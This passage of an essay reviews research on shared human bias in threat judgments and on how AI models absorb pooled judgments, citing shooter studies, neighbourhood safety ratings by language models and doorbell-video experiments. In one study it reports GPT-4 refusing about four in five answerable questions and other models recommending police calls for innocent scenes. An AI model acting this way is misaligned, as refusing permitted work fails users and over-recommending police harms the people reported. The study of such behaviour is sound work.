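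More than 90% of players shot one particular unarmed black man. Five other pictures fooled over a third of them. Correll and colleagues suspected that details in the pictures had confused players, such as a stripe on one man's shorts that looked like a gun. They left all six pictures out of the figures above. When the six were included, the racial difference in mistaken shootings was no longer statistically significant.

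Players shot unarmed men of either race less than 17% of the time on average, so a majority vote would correctly classify nearly all of them as unarmed, despite the racial bias. But it would misclassify the man whom 90% of players shot, perhaps because of his clothes or pose. People can share an error about one picture for reasons unrelated to a stereotype.

Correll and colleagues also found that, among 45 students, the bias correlated at 0.37 with how strongly they thought American culture portrays black people as violent, but only at 0.05 with whether they held that view themselves. In another sample, 25 black and 21 white adults from Denver showed similar amounts of bias. The researchers concluded that just knowing the stereotype may be enough to produce the bias, which would make it very widely shared.

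Their later data fit this explanation less well. In *Across the Thin Blue Line*, Correll, Park and colleagues (2007) tested 127 civilians at Denver's motor vehicle offices, 124 Denver police officers and 113 officers from 14 states. Among the civilians, bias in speed correlated at 0.20 with personal belief in the stereotype and only 0.09 with awareness of it, which reverses the earlier pattern.

All three groups showed racial bias in how quickly they responded. Residents also had a significantly lower threshold for shooting black men, whereas the Denver officers' difference fell just short of significance and the other officers showed none. Correll and colleagues attribute the officers' apparent advantage to training, and their experiment training students supported this explanation. But the racial difference in thresholds did not vary significantly among the three groups, so the officers'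 advantage over residents is uncertain.

An average bias could come from a few people with a strong bias or from nearly everyone with a weak one. We can roughly estimate which is closer to the truth from the published test statistics. We first divide a sample's average racial difference by the standard deviation of that difference across people. If the differences follow a bell curve, we can use this ratio to calculate how many people lean against black men. Squaring the average difference and dividing by the mean of the squared differences gives the part of the bias that people have in common, like *b*² in the formula for a crowd's error.

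| Sample | Measure | People who lean against black men | Part of squared bias in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 students, 2002 | Threshold | 78% | 36% |
| 127 Denver residents, 2007 | Threshold | 58% | 4% |
| 124 Denver officers, 2007 | Threshold | 56% | 3% |
| 127 Denver residents, 2007 | Speed | 76% | 34% |
| 124 Denver officers, 2007 | Speed | 83% | 49% |
| 113 officers from 14 states, 2007 | Speed | 78% | 38% |

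The last column probably understates how much people share, especially for thresholds. Players in the 2007 game made mistakes on fewer than one trial in twenty, so a single mistake could change someone's estimated threshold considerably. The calculation counts that noise as a real difference between people.

Some differences between people also depend on the test. *Towards a Process-level Understanding of Correspondence among Indirect Measures of Racial Threat Stereotypes* (Laukenmann and Calanchini, 2025) reports a study in which 372 people took the shooter task and two other tests, with the pictures, deadlines and number of trials matched. In the weapon test, people saw a face and then identified an object as a gun or a tool. The Implicit Association Test compared how quickly people sorted faces and objects when black faces shared a key with weapons and when they shared one with harmless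 objects. Bias scores on the shooter task and the weapon test correlated moderately, but neither correlated with scores on the Implicit Association Test. Someone with an unusually strong bias on one test may therefore look ordinary on another.

The average bias has held up reasonably well, though it is small. In 2015 the psychologists Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin combined 42 shooter studies. Pacific Standard's *Many Are Quicker to Shoot If the Target Is Black* reported that players were quicker to shoot armed black men and slower to decide not to shoot unarmed ones, and that they had a lower threshold for shooting black men. The average differences were about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations.

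Results differ on where the bias appears, and sometimes on whether it appears at all. *Pulling away from the trigger*, which had a large sample, found a racial difference for armed men but none for unarmed men. In Germany, Stelter, Essien and colleagues found no bias in speed or errors among 330 police officers and civilians. But in *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups*, over 400 police officers and civilians responded faster and more accurately to armed Arab men than to armed white men.

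Cesario's broader objection, in *What can experimental studies of bias tell us about real-world group disparities?* (2021), is that laboratory tasks leave out information people use in real encounters, such as how a suspect behaves. Pleskac, Cesario and colleagues later put 659 Milwaukee officers in a simulator with video scenarios and a realistic handgun. They report in *Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator* that officers mistakenly shot unarmed black suspects more often than unarmed white ones, but only when the suspects were not antagonistic. In their model, the difference came from how officers processed evidence rather than from an initial readiness to shoot.

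The simulator results support part of Cesario's objection, because whether race made a difference depended on the suspect's behaviour. But the bias did appear when that behaviour gave officers the least reason for alarm, so it isn't just a product of crude video games.

### Streets

Residents have years to form an opinion about how much crime there is in their neighbourhood. In *Black Neighbors, Higher Crime?*, Quillian and Pager (2001) matched surveys from Chicago, Seattle and Baltimore with census data and police statistics. They found that people thought there was more crime where more of the residents were young black men, even after controlling for two measures of crime and other neighbourhood characteristics.

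Police statistics are an imperfect measure of crime, so Sampson and Raudenbush (2004), in *Seeing Disorder*, had researchers observe the streets directly. They compared the observers' records of disorder, such as litter and graffiti, with what residents of about 500 small areas of Chicago reported. Residents reported more disorder where there was more of it, but an area's racial and economic make-up predicted their answers better than the observed disorder did. Residents of all races perceived more disorder in areas with more poverty and a larger share of minority residents, even where observers had recorded the same amount.

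Different groups can give similar answers because they share a stereotype. In Chicago, all the groups shifted in the same direction, including those the stereotype targets. This is a problem for Place Pulse, whose builders inferred from similar answers across groups that their data had no significant cultural bias.

A sceptic can reply that the observers missed some disorder because they saw each street briefly, whereas residents know what happens there at night. If areas with more minority residents also had more of this missed disorder, residents might have been right to report it. Sampson and Raudenbush controlled for many other characteristics, including police-recorded crime, which makes this explanation less likely but can't rule it out.

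Even if the whole difference is bias, the result describes how average perceptions differ between areas. It doesn't measure how much of one resident's error the neighbours share.

### Faces

Psychologists often report that people agree strongly about which faces look trustworthy or dominant, but this agreement is usually between average ratings, which can be much more alike than individual ratings. If any two raters' scores correlate at only 0.2, the average scores of 30 raters will correlate at about 0.88 with those of another 30. The averages can therefore agree closely even when most of the variation in a single rater's scores comes from personal taste or noise.

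How much of a judgment is personal also depends on the trait being judged. *What's in a face?* (Kleider-Offutt, Meacham and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research which found that judgments of character, such as dominance, depend more on who is judging than judgments of appearance, such as attractiveness, do.

To test which features make a face look threatening, the researchers then showed 341 students 27 computer-generated faces for half a second each. The faces varied in nose width, lip fullness, and skin texture and brightness. Students rated faces with wide noses and thin lips as more threatening. The students came from several racial groups, of which black students were the largest, but the raters' race, age and gender made no difference.

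Wide noses also made faces look more stereotypically black. Full lips did too, but they made faces look less threatening, so the students were not simply rating how black a face looked. The faces did not belong to real people, so the experiment cannot show whether the ratings were accurate.

*Accuracy and Consensus in Judgments of Trustworthiness From Faces* (Rule, Krendl and colleagues, 2013) compared impressions with behaviour. Corporate criminals looked no less trustworthy to raters than honest executives, and military criminals looked no less trustworthy than war heroes. When the researchers tempted students to cheat on a test, ratings of the students' faces did not predict who cheated. The study measured trustworthiness rather than threat and covered only particular kinds of wrongdoing, but its results give no reason to treat agreement about a face as evidence about the person.

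Mistaken identifications suggest that such impressions can do harm. Kleider-Offutt and colleagues describe an earlier study of black men whom DNA evidence had cleared after they went to prison. Independent raters thought the men whom witnesses had misidentified looked more stereotypically black than those convicted for other reasons. The truth is unusually clear in these cases, but we can't calculate from them how often witnesses make this mistake.

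### The bias of crowds

Keith Payne and two colleagues proposed in 2017 that implicit bias is mainly a property of places. In their "bias of crowds" model, surroundings bring a stereotype to mind in whoever is there. Payne and Vuletich (2018) compare implicit bias to the wave in a sports stadium. The wave's position is a better predictor of whether a fan is about to stand up than how much the fan likes standing.

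People's scores on an implicit test explain less than 20% of the variation in their scores on the same test a few weeks later. Group averages are much steadier. *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model* (Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg, 2021) reports that in a study on 18 college campuses, individual scores at two times correlated at only 0.25, while campus averages correlated at 0.72.

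Connor and Evers (2020) replied that averaging would produce this pattern for any poorly measured individual trait, provided that groups differ a little, because the errors cancel and the small group differences become visible. To mock the model, they averaged scores by day of the week. Bias was slightly higher on Sundays and lowest on Fridays, and these averages were almost perfectly stable, with a correlation of 0.95. They said the model's logic would make implicit bias a property of weekdays.

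Payne and colleagues accept the arithmetic and say it was always part of their model. They don't find the weekday result absurd either. If discrimination across the country were a little more common on Sundays, that would be worth knowing, even though we could infer almost nothing about one person from the day.

Campus averages can be stable over time even if campuses have very little influence on any one student. Suppose campuses account for 2% of the variation in students' scores, lasting differences between students for 23%, and day-to-day noise for the other 75%. One student's scores at two times will correlate at 0.25. Averaging over a hundred students divides the variation from lasting differences and noise by 100, to 0.23 and 0.75, but leaves the campus part at 2. Campus averages at the two times then correlate at about 0.75, close to the real figure.

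The argument about places also leaves out bias that everyone shares, which matters most for pooling. Comparing campuses or counties shows only how they differ. If everyone in the country had the same bias, the county averages would be equal and could not predict where the police kill or stop more black people.

The county averages are very similar. In *Racial Bias in Police Traffic Stops*, Stelter, Essien and colleagues (2022) used results from white Americans who had taken a version of the Implicit Association Test with weapons and harmless objects. A score of zero means no difference between the races. In the 368 counties with more than 150 respondents, the averages centred on 0.36 with a standard deviation of only 0.03, so nearly all of them differed from zero in the same direction. The respondents were volunteers on a website, and associating a group with weapons is not the same as misjudging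 a particular man. But this similarity is stronger evidence of a shared association than any correlation between counties.

### Regional bias and the police

Researchers have used the small differences between regions to predict how police treat people. In *Disproportionate Use of Lethal Force in Policing* (2018), Hehman, Flake and Calanchini combined implicit test scores with a newspaper's database of 875 people police killed in the first nine months of 2015. In the 196 metropolitan and smaller urban areas they studied, black people were about 12% of the population and 23% of those killed.

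They first examined 135 areas with enough test results. The disproportion was larger where white residents showed more implicit prejudice, meaning a preference for white people over black people. Residents' openly stated prejudice did not significantly predict it. They then added scores for the association between black people and weapons, using the 81 areas where these were available. This threat stereotype predicted the disproportion better than implicit prejudice did.

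The first model, with fifteen predictors and 135 areas, explained 14% of the variation between areas, but a model of that size would explain about 11% on average by chance alone. The second, with sixteen predictors and 81 areas, explained 34%, compared with about 20% on average by chance. The link with the threat stereotype was statistically strong on its own, but Hehman and colleagues warn that it could run in either direction, since news of police killings might strengthen residents' association between black people and danger.

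Stelter and colleagues had far more data for traffic stops, with 134 million stops by state patrols in 1,413 counties. On average, the black share of stopped drivers was 2.75 percentage points higher than the black share of residents. The disproportion was greater where white residents were more prejudiced, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.36 depending on the measure and the minimum number of respondents per county. The correlations with threat stereotypes were weaker and less consistent, between 0.00 and 0.19.

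So the threat stereotype was the better predictor of killings and the worse predictor of stops. This may be because an officer can stop a speeding car without feeling threatened. Hostility towards black drivers, or leniency towards white ones, could also produce this pattern. The result for killings comes from only 81 areas and may not hold up. Neither study measured what officers perceived, so neither can show how much of an officer's error other officers share.

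### Twenty people judging the same defendant

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, came closest to the ideal test. For each of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, they had 20 people recruited online predict whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. Each participant read short descriptions, drawn from the records of 50 defendants, that gave age, sex and criminal history, and learned after every answer whether it was right. The descriptions left out race for one group of 400 participants and included it for another 400.

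Dressel and Farid then pooled the 20 answers for each defendant by majority vote. In the table, a false alarm is a defendant who was predicted to commit another crime but had no later crime on record, and a miss is a defendant who was predicted not to but did have one on record.

| | Race hidden | Race shown |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one participant | 62.1% | 62.3% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 67.0% | 66.5% |
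| Majority's false alarms, black defendants | 37.1% | 40.0% |
| Majority's false alarms, white defendants | 27.2% | 26.2% |
| Majority's misses, black defendants | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Majority's misses, white defendants | 40.3% | 42.1% |

With race hidden, pooling 20 people's judgments by vote reduced the error rate from 37.9% to 33%, which removed about an eighth of the mistakes. Some of the remaining error comes from unpredictable behavior rather than shared bias, because some people with long records stay out of trouble and some with short ones don't. Dressel and Farid found that a simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time, about as often as the crowd. The crowd had apparently got nearly everything it could from the descriptions, and most of the remaining error reflects the limit that Dietrich and List describe for jurors who all see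 the same evidence.

The difference in false alarms looks more like a stereotype, but it was already 10 points when nobody could see the defendants' race. Criminal history can stand in for race, because black defendants in the county tended to have more previous offences. A group with longer records will also contain more people who look risky but don't reoffend, so even an unprejudiced judge would raise more false alarms about it.

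In the county's records, about 51% of black defendants and 39% of white ones reoffended, a gap of 12 points. Given its error rates with race hidden, the majority would predict another crime for about 54% of black and 40% of white defendants. That gap of 14 points is only slightly larger than the recorded one. Showing race widens the predicted gap to about 17 points.

Dressel and Farid found that showing participants a defendant's race had no significant effect on accuracy or fairness. The results shifted in the direction a shared stereotype would produce, but the shift could be chance. The feedback participants received may also have reduced any bias, because someone who kept overpredicting crime could see it and adjust. People who label street recordings or online comments usually get no such feedback.

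### When the records are biased too

All of these calculations treat the records as the truth. But the Broward County records show who was arrested again, so a person who commits a crime without being caught counts as not having reoffended.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, and 500 people in each group commit another crime. The police watch the first group more closely, so they catch 60% of its offenders but only 40% of the second group's. The records will show 300 reoffenders in the first group and 200 in the second. A rater who correctly expects the groups to behave alike will seem to underestimate the first group or overestimate the second. A rater who shares the police's suspicion of the first group will seem well calibrated.

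The scoring of individual judgments also becomes unreliable. In the first group, 200 of the 700 people with clean records did offend, as did 300 of the 800 in the second. When a rater correctly predicts that one of these 500 people will offend, the researcher counts the prediction as a false alarm.

Ross, Winterhalder and McElreath (2020), in *Racial Disparities in Police Use of Deadly Force Against Unarmed Individuals Persist*, compared incidents that American police departments report to the FBI with a national survey that asks a random sample of people about crimes against them. In almost every year and category of crime they examined, the police data showed a larger racial difference in offending than the survey did. Ross and colleagues think the survey is less likely to reflect where the police concentrate their efforts. Its weakness is that it depends on how victims perceived the offender.

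The choice of comparison can distort results as much as the data can. Cesario and colleagues argued in 2019 that police killings should be compared with each group's crime rate instead of its population size, since officers mostly shoot people in violent situations. Ross and colleagues agree when the suspects were armed, and find that those killings were roughly proportional to violent crime as measured in the survey. But people who are unarmed and not committing a crime belong to a different population. If police killed such people 2.6 times as often when they were black, the crime-rate comparison would show no disparity.

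After correcting for this, Ross and colleagues found strong evidence that police killed unarmed black people disproportionately. Their correction assumes that everyone who was unarmed came from the non-criminal population, which they admit is only approximately true.

### How large the shared part is

No single percentage covers all threat judgments. For split-second reactions to black men in the United States, a reasonable reading is that about three quarters of people lean the same way, and that at least a third of the measured racial bias in speed is common to them. For the decision to shoot, estimates of the shared part of the bias run from almost nothing to more than a third, too wide a range to rely on. These estimates of shared bias are fractions of the racial bias, not of all mistakes. In the 2002 game, most mistaken shootings of black men would have happened even if players had treated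 them like white men.

Much more of the error is shared in predictions of reoffending, where seven eighths of the mistakes remained after pooling people's judgments. Only a small and uncertain part of that shared error looks like a racial stereotype. The rest comes mainly from descriptions that contained too little information. A company with the same problem would gain more from giving its raters better information than from looking for less prejudiced raters.

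The evidence on streets and faces suggests that raters err in the same direction, but it doesn't establish how much of their error is shared. To estimate that, researchers would need each rater's answers, ideally given twice to measure noise, and a trustworthy outcome for every item. Evidence about stereotypes of groups other than black Americans is even more limited, and written threats like the barbecue reply have no recorded outcomes to check judgments against.

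## What AI models learn from pooled human judgments

Suppose the company saves money by paying for one vote on each jacket recording instead of a hundred. A program trained on those votes will still end up close to the crowd's average, even though nobody pooled them first, because training averages them.

Engineers usually train the program to predict the probability, *q*, that a rater will answer "attack". The penalty is −ln *q* if she does and −ln(1 − *q*) if she doesn't, so a confident wrong prediction draws a large penalty. For the harmless gestures by men from group B, in which 55% of raters see an attack, the average penalty over thousands of recordings is −0.55 ln *q* − 0.45 ln(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *q* is 0.55. The program has no data on who cast each vote, so it can't allow for a rater who was robbed last month. But the recordings show the man, so the program learns how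 raters in general respond to men like him.

If the company then wants a yes or a no, the program gives the likelier answer. It answers "attack" for all of these men in group B, where 55% of raters see one, and "no attack" for all of those in group A, where only 40% do. The raters' 15-point gap becomes 100 points, as it would in a majority vote of a very large crowd.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, pool opinions that nobody wrote down as labels. In the main stage of training, a model predicts the next word across billions of web pages, under the same kind of penalty. Someone who posts that she would never walk through a certain neighbourhood at night is in effect adding her opinion to the pool. But prolific writers add many opinions, and few people post about an uneventful walk home. Developers also train the model on ratings of its answers, which can move it away from the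 opinions on the web. So a language model might inherit all or only some of the bias people share, or pick up errors that people don't have.

### Impressions of faces

CLIP, a type of model that OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns from web pictures and their captions. Training adjusts the model to match each picture more closely to its own caption than to others. A researcher can then check whether a face matches "a photo of someone who is outgoing" better than "a photo of someone who is shy", although nobody trained the model to judge personality.

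In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) tested 43 CLIP models on 1,004 computer-generated faces. At least 30 people had rated each face on 34 attributes, and the researchers measured how closely each model's scores followed the average ratings. The more people agreed about an attribute, the more closely the models tended to follow their ratings, with a correlation between 0.72 and 0.76 across the 34 attributes in all three families of models.

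The amount of training data also mattered, though less than agreement did. The table shows the average correlation between models' scores and people's ratings for three attributes:

| Attribute | 80 million pictures | 400 million | 2.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Dominant | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The faces don't belong to real people, so the trustworthiness ratings can't be accurate judgments of anyone's character. Models trained on the largest dataset learned a shared impression with no basis in fact.

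It is less clear that the models learned these judgments because people share them. People agree about smiles because smiles are easy to see, and captions probably mention them for the same reason, so visibility may partly explain why the models learned the judgments people agree on. Agreement also failed to predict some results: the models' scores for whether a face was black or white were much lower than the raters' agreement would suggest. Wolfe and colleagues did not test "threatening". The nearest attribute on their list is probably dominance, which the models barely learned.

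In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) showed photographs of 1,505 real faces to eight models that answer questions about pictures. They asked nine multiple-choice legal questions, including whether the person likely posed a security threat and whether the person looked more like a criminal or a law-abiding civilian. They counted "Cannot tell" as the right answer to both because a face can't settle either question.

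GPT-5.2 gave the expected answer to 86% of the legal questions and Llama-3.2-Vision to only 7%, with an average of 60% across the eight models. The share of answers that counted against the person differed by an average of only about 2 percentage points between races, and by about the same between men and women. Khazaie and colleagues also asked for a one-sentence answer to "Does this person look like a threat in this image?", but they report the results only together with those of eleven other questions, so the gap on the threat question could be larger than that average.

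Even if the small gaps between groups are accurate, they are not very reassuring. On questions about a person's role or status that the picture couldn't answer, Llama-3.2-Vision chose something other than "Cannot tell" 99% of the time, at almost the same rate for every group. A test that only compared groups would miss that the model was guessing about everyone. People also tend to read character from faces, and many people can share a bias of this kind even if it favours no group.

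### What a neighbourhood's name adds

Judgments about places allow a stronger test, because researchers can compare them with recorded crime. In *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) asked seven language models to rate how safe it is to walk alone at night in 77 Chicago neighbourhoods and 109 Los Angeles neighbourhoods, from 1 (extremely dangerous) to 10 (extremely safe). They averaged the ten possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, which is more like taking a crowd's mean rating than its majority vote.

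AI models rated the safety of neighbourhoods identified by name, map coordinates, or both. Given only coordinates, most of the models rated every neighbourhood almost the same. Given names, they varied their ratings more, and mostly rated the more dangerous neighbourhoods as less safe. In Chicago, the correlation between a model's safety ratings and the violent crime rate ranged from −0.38 to −0.80. A neighbourhood's name therefore gives a model some real information about danger.

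In Los Angeles, the name also led all seven models to give lower safety ratings to neighbourhoods with more Hispanic residents than to others with similar crime rates and incomes. The table shows how many points a model's rating changed when the share of Hispanic residents, or of black residents in Chicago, rose by one standard deviation, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Los Angeles, Hispanic share | Chicago, black share |
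|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.06 (−0.11 to −0.01) | +0.06 (−0.01 to +0.13) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 (−0.40 to −0.18) | +0.03 (−0.12 to +0.23) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.19 (−0.35 to −0.03) | 0.00 (−0.17 to +0.23) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.62 (−0.87 to −0.37) | +0.27 (−0.06 to +0.69) |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.44 (−0.60 to −0.25) | +0.14 (−0.10 to +0.43) |
| GPT-4o | −0.49 (−0.67 to −0.31) | −0.33 (−0.54 to −0.07) |
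| DeepSeek V4 | −0.52 (−0.74 to −0.30) | +0.13 (−0.20 to +0.50) |

If two Los Angeles neighbourhoods had the same crime rate and household income, but one was 11% Hispanic and the other 78%, GPT-4o-mini would rate the more Hispanic one 1.14 points less safe. According to Nguyen and Lin, that is about as large as the gap that crime alone creates between its ratings of the city's safest and most dangerous neighbourhoods.

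They checked the result by matching 28 pairs of Los Angeles neighbourhoods that had nearly equal crime rates but very different Hispanic population shares. On average, every model rated the more Hispanic neighbourhoods less safe, by 0.18 to 2.30 points. DeepSeek V4, the newest of the seven models, had the largest gap. The matching did not account for income, so some of these gaps may reflect poverty.

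Chicago is harder to interpret. The share of black residents and the rate of violent crime correlate at 0.75 there, so a model that responded only to crime would give much the same ratings as one that responded only to race. Nguyen and Lin conclude that they can't tell from Chicago whether the models penalise black neighbourhoods beyond what crime would justify. But for every model except GPT-4o, the Chicago interval excludes a penalty as large as its estimate for Los Angeles. If these six models do penalise black neighbourhoods in Chicago for more than crime, the penalty is probably smaller than the one they give Hispanic neighbourhoods in Los Angeles.

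Police records could distort these results, as they can distort predictions of reoffending. Nguyen and Lin therefore separated homicides, which the police nearly always hear about, from offences such as trespassing and drug possession, which officers tend to find where they patrol. In Chicago, every model's ratings followed homicides and showed no consistent link with the patrol-driven offences once homicides were accounted for. This comparison is rough because the two kinds of offence are strongly correlated across Chicago's areas (0.89). In Los Angeles, they are almost unrelated, and the two models that Nguyen and Lin checked there showed the same pattern as in Chicago.

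Hiding neighbourhood names would remove the bias from most of the models' ratings, but it would also remove the accuracy, because these models have learned almost nothing about individual coordinates. GPT-4o's ratings, however, varied considerably between coordinates, and it still rated the more Hispanic neighbourhood of a matched pair 0.34 points lower when it was given no names. As models get better at geography, hiding names may protect fewer neighbourhoods.

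Giving the model crime data didn't solve the problem either. When Nguyen and Lin told GPT-4o-mini how a neighbourhood's crime rate ranked within its city, the correlation between its ratings and the share of black residents in Chicago weakened from −0.50 to −0.33. In Los Angeles, the correlation with the Hispanic share did not weaken. They also placed neighbourhoods in the wrong city, asking for example about "the Englewood neighborhood of Los Angeles", although Englewood is in Chicago. The new ratings correlated at 0.89 with the originals, so the model was mostly responding to the name itself.

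In areas with more minority residents, people living in Chicago also reported more disorder than observers had recorded, so a model trained on what people write could easily pick up a similar bias. But Nguyen and Lin collected no human ratings, so we can't tell whether the models' penalty in Los Angeles is larger or smaller than the one residents would apply. The more accurate a model was about the geography of Los Angeles, the stronger the link it showed between names and the Hispanic share. The rank correlation across the seven models was 0.94, which is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the weaker pattern in Chicago could easily be.

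### The crowd's ranking with a different threshold

A model can agree with a crowd about which streets look worse but disagree about how bad a street must look to count as unsafe. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception*, Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2025) had four models label Place Pulse pictures from 56 cities as safe or unsafe, then compared the answers with labels based on volunteers' clicks.

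| | Scenes called unsafe | Correlation with the crowd across cities |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd labels | 51.0% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 24.9% | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.7% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18.7% | 0.70 |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 5.5% | 0.60 |

The models ranked the cities in roughly the same order as the crowd but classified far fewer scenes as unsafe. This is evidence that a model doesn't simply reproduce its raters' opinions. However, the crowd's figure of 51% depends on a cutoff that Beneduce and colleagues chose. The volunteers only picked which of two streets looked safer, so the researchers had to decide the score below which a scene would count as unsafe. A lower cutoff would have brought the crowd's figure closer to the models'.

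The models also relied on similar cues to one another. They tended to explain "safe" ratings with words such as "well-maintained", "residential" and "trees", and "unsafe" ratings with words such as "dilapidated", "abandoned" and "isolated". If the volunteers overestimated the danger of streets with peeling paint, models that use these cues would probably rank those streets too low for safety, even if they rarely called a street "unsafe". Comparing the models with the volunteers can't reveal this error, because both would make it.

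The models' thresholds for calling a scene unsafe changed a great deal when Beneduce and colleagues told them whom to imitate. GPT-5.1 called about 19% of scenes unsafe with no such instruction, 24.5% when playing a man, and 46.5% when playing a woman. All four models rated scenes as more dangerous when playing a woman or a Native American, and three of the four did so when playing a black person. The default answers agreed most with those of the male persona.

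This does not necessarily contradict the first Place Pulse study, which found that gender did not drive volunteers' preferences. For most of the models, switching persona raised or lowered the share of scenes rated unsafe in every city but left the order of the cities nearly unchanged, and a comparison between two pictures can't detect a change like that. Women might be warier than men of every street and still choose the same ones when comparing pictures. But a female persona's answers are a model's simulation of what women fear. Beneduce and colleagues did not check them against the answers of actual women, and a stereotype about women could produce the same numbers.

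In a home-security product, the threshold would determine whether someone calls the police. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) gave three AI models frames from 928 videos that owners of Amazon Ring doorbell cameras had shared online. Paid annotators had watched the videos and judged that 39% showed a theft or a break-in. The researchers asked the models, in separate prompts, "Is there a crime happening?" and "Should the police be called?"

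Gemini never classified a case as a crime in progress, but it recommended calling the police in about 45% of cases. Claude 3 Sonnet recommended it about as often, though it classified only 12% of cases as crimes. In videos where the annotators saw no crime, Claude recommended calling the police 43.0% of the time, Gemini 38.5% and GPT-4 11.9%. GPT-4 refused to answer about four times in five, and its figure covers only the cases it answered.

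These answers don't strictly contradict each other, since a cautious homeowner might call the police about something that is probably innocent. But they show a very low threshold for calling, and the man at the door suffers most of the consequences. Jain and colleagues think it unlikely that residents would call so readily, but they did not ask any residents, so the models may or may not share this bias with people.

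The evidence on race in the Ring videos is mixed. Dark skin did not make any model more likely to recommend calling the police. GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend it in neighbourhoods with more white residents, after allowing for the activity, the time of day and other features. If this effect is real, the models must have responded to something visible in the frames, because nobody told them where the cameras were. But a simple comparison of the videos without a crime showed no significant difference between mostly white neighbourhoods and the rest. When there was a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police more often in mostly white neighbourhoods. All three models are more than two years old, and their successors may behave differently.

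### Simulated reasonable people

If a model has learned what ordinary people think, a court could ask it what a reasonable person would have done, rather than leave twelve jurors to imagine one. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) proposes a modest version of this, in which judges would consult models roughly as they consult a dictionary, to check their own guesses about ordinary opinion.

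To test whether models can reproduce that opinion, Arbel repeated three published experiments using simulated people, telling each model to play a specific person, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic woman with a high-school education. Arbel ran each case in a new session with no memory of the others, so a model couldn't detect what the experiment was varying and adjust its answers to fit.

One of the original experiments was Jaeger's on negligence, in which people judged someone who had caused an accident by not taking a precaution. They judged that person about 5.0 points more harshly, on a 21-point scale, when 90% of people took the precaution than when only 10% did. Whether the precaution was cheap enough to be worth taking made a difference of only 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. With Arbel's simulated people, how common the precaution was also mattered more than its cost, but both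 effects were larger, at 9.7 and 4.4 points.

The other two experiments dealt with consent obtained by deception and with hidden fees in contracts, and there too most models reproduced the direction of people's judgments better than the size. None of the three experiments concerns self-defence, but the exaggeration matters for a standard based on the typical person's fear. If simulated jurors give twice as much weight as real ones to what most people do, they might also be readier to excuse a fear because most people share it. Researchers would have to test that on cases like the jacket recording before using a model to judge one.

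The number of simulated answers can also mislead. Arbel planned 5,544 of them for the negligence experiment, compared with 99 people in the original, so the averages are very precise. But the answers all came from seven models, and running more sessions makes each model's average more precise without removing any bias the model has.

Arbel thinks simulated people are most useful where the law asks what ordinary people believe, for instance whether an advertisement would mislead them. Arbel considers them least suited to deciding normative tests, such as the one in the US Supreme Court's ruling on when police may use deadly force. A model could still show a judge that a ruling departs from common opinion, so that the judge has to defend the departure.

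Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco published a larger comparison, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, in September 2026. They asked 26 models 25 questions about reasonable amounts, repeating each question twenty times per model. They also recruited 500 people and asked about half of them for reasonable amounts and the rest for ideal ones. Thirteen of the questions came from Tobia's experiments, including the one about how long a criminal defendant should wait for trial.

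The models' typical answers were mostly within the range of people's, but there were some large differences:

| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

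Patel and colleagues see signs here that models are biased towards governments and companies. But the models may sometimes have been repeating rules from their training data. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, and many survey respondents wouldn't have known that. Nearly all the models also answered that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering, which is a common legal rule. Answers that repeat legal rules, even sensible answers, aren't evidence of what ordinary people think.

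The models' answers were usually more uniform than people's. In a table covering 22 of the questions, the models' typical distance from their median was smaller than people's on 13, larger on five and the same on four. Disagreement among people about what is reasonable can hang a jury or move it towards an acquittal, and a panel of models that all answer "24 hours" would hide that disagreement.

Patel and colleagues also found that, across all 25 questions, every family of models answered more like men than women, and more like white, older and more educated respondents than everyone else. The differences are small, between 0.10 and 0.25 standard deviations. The significance tests add little, because the researchers drew simulated pairs of people and models thousands of times, and with enough draws even a trivial difference becomes significant. The consistency across families is better evidence,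 though models trained on similar data would be consistent anyway.

All 25 questions are about quantities, and none is about fear of an attack. A model could correctly estimate how long a traffic stop should take and still rate a man reaching into his jacket as much more or much less threatening than a juror would.

### Panels of models

A developer who doesn't trust one model might ask several and take a majority vote. As with people, whether this helps depends on how often each model is right and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

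A majority vote among the models would probably hurt on the street pictures, if we take the crowd's labels as the standard. Gemini called 24.9% of scenes unsafe, while the crowd labelled 51% unsafe. Even with no false alarms, Gemini caught at most 49% of the unsafe scenes. The same limit is 45% for Qwen and 37% for GPT-5.1. If the three models made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would catch no more than about 40%. This is Condorcet's theorem in reverse, because each model misses more than half of the unsafe scenes.

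The models don't seem to make their mistakes independently. Beneduce and colleagues looked at the pictures on which all four models agreed with each other but not with the volunteers, and found that the models had almost always said "safe". A developer who treated unanimous answers as the most reliable would miss this. Nobody has checked how safe the streets are, so the models could be right and the volunteers too nervous. But if all four models learned the same tendency to say "safe" from similar training, their agreement is no better evidence that they are right than one model's answer would be.

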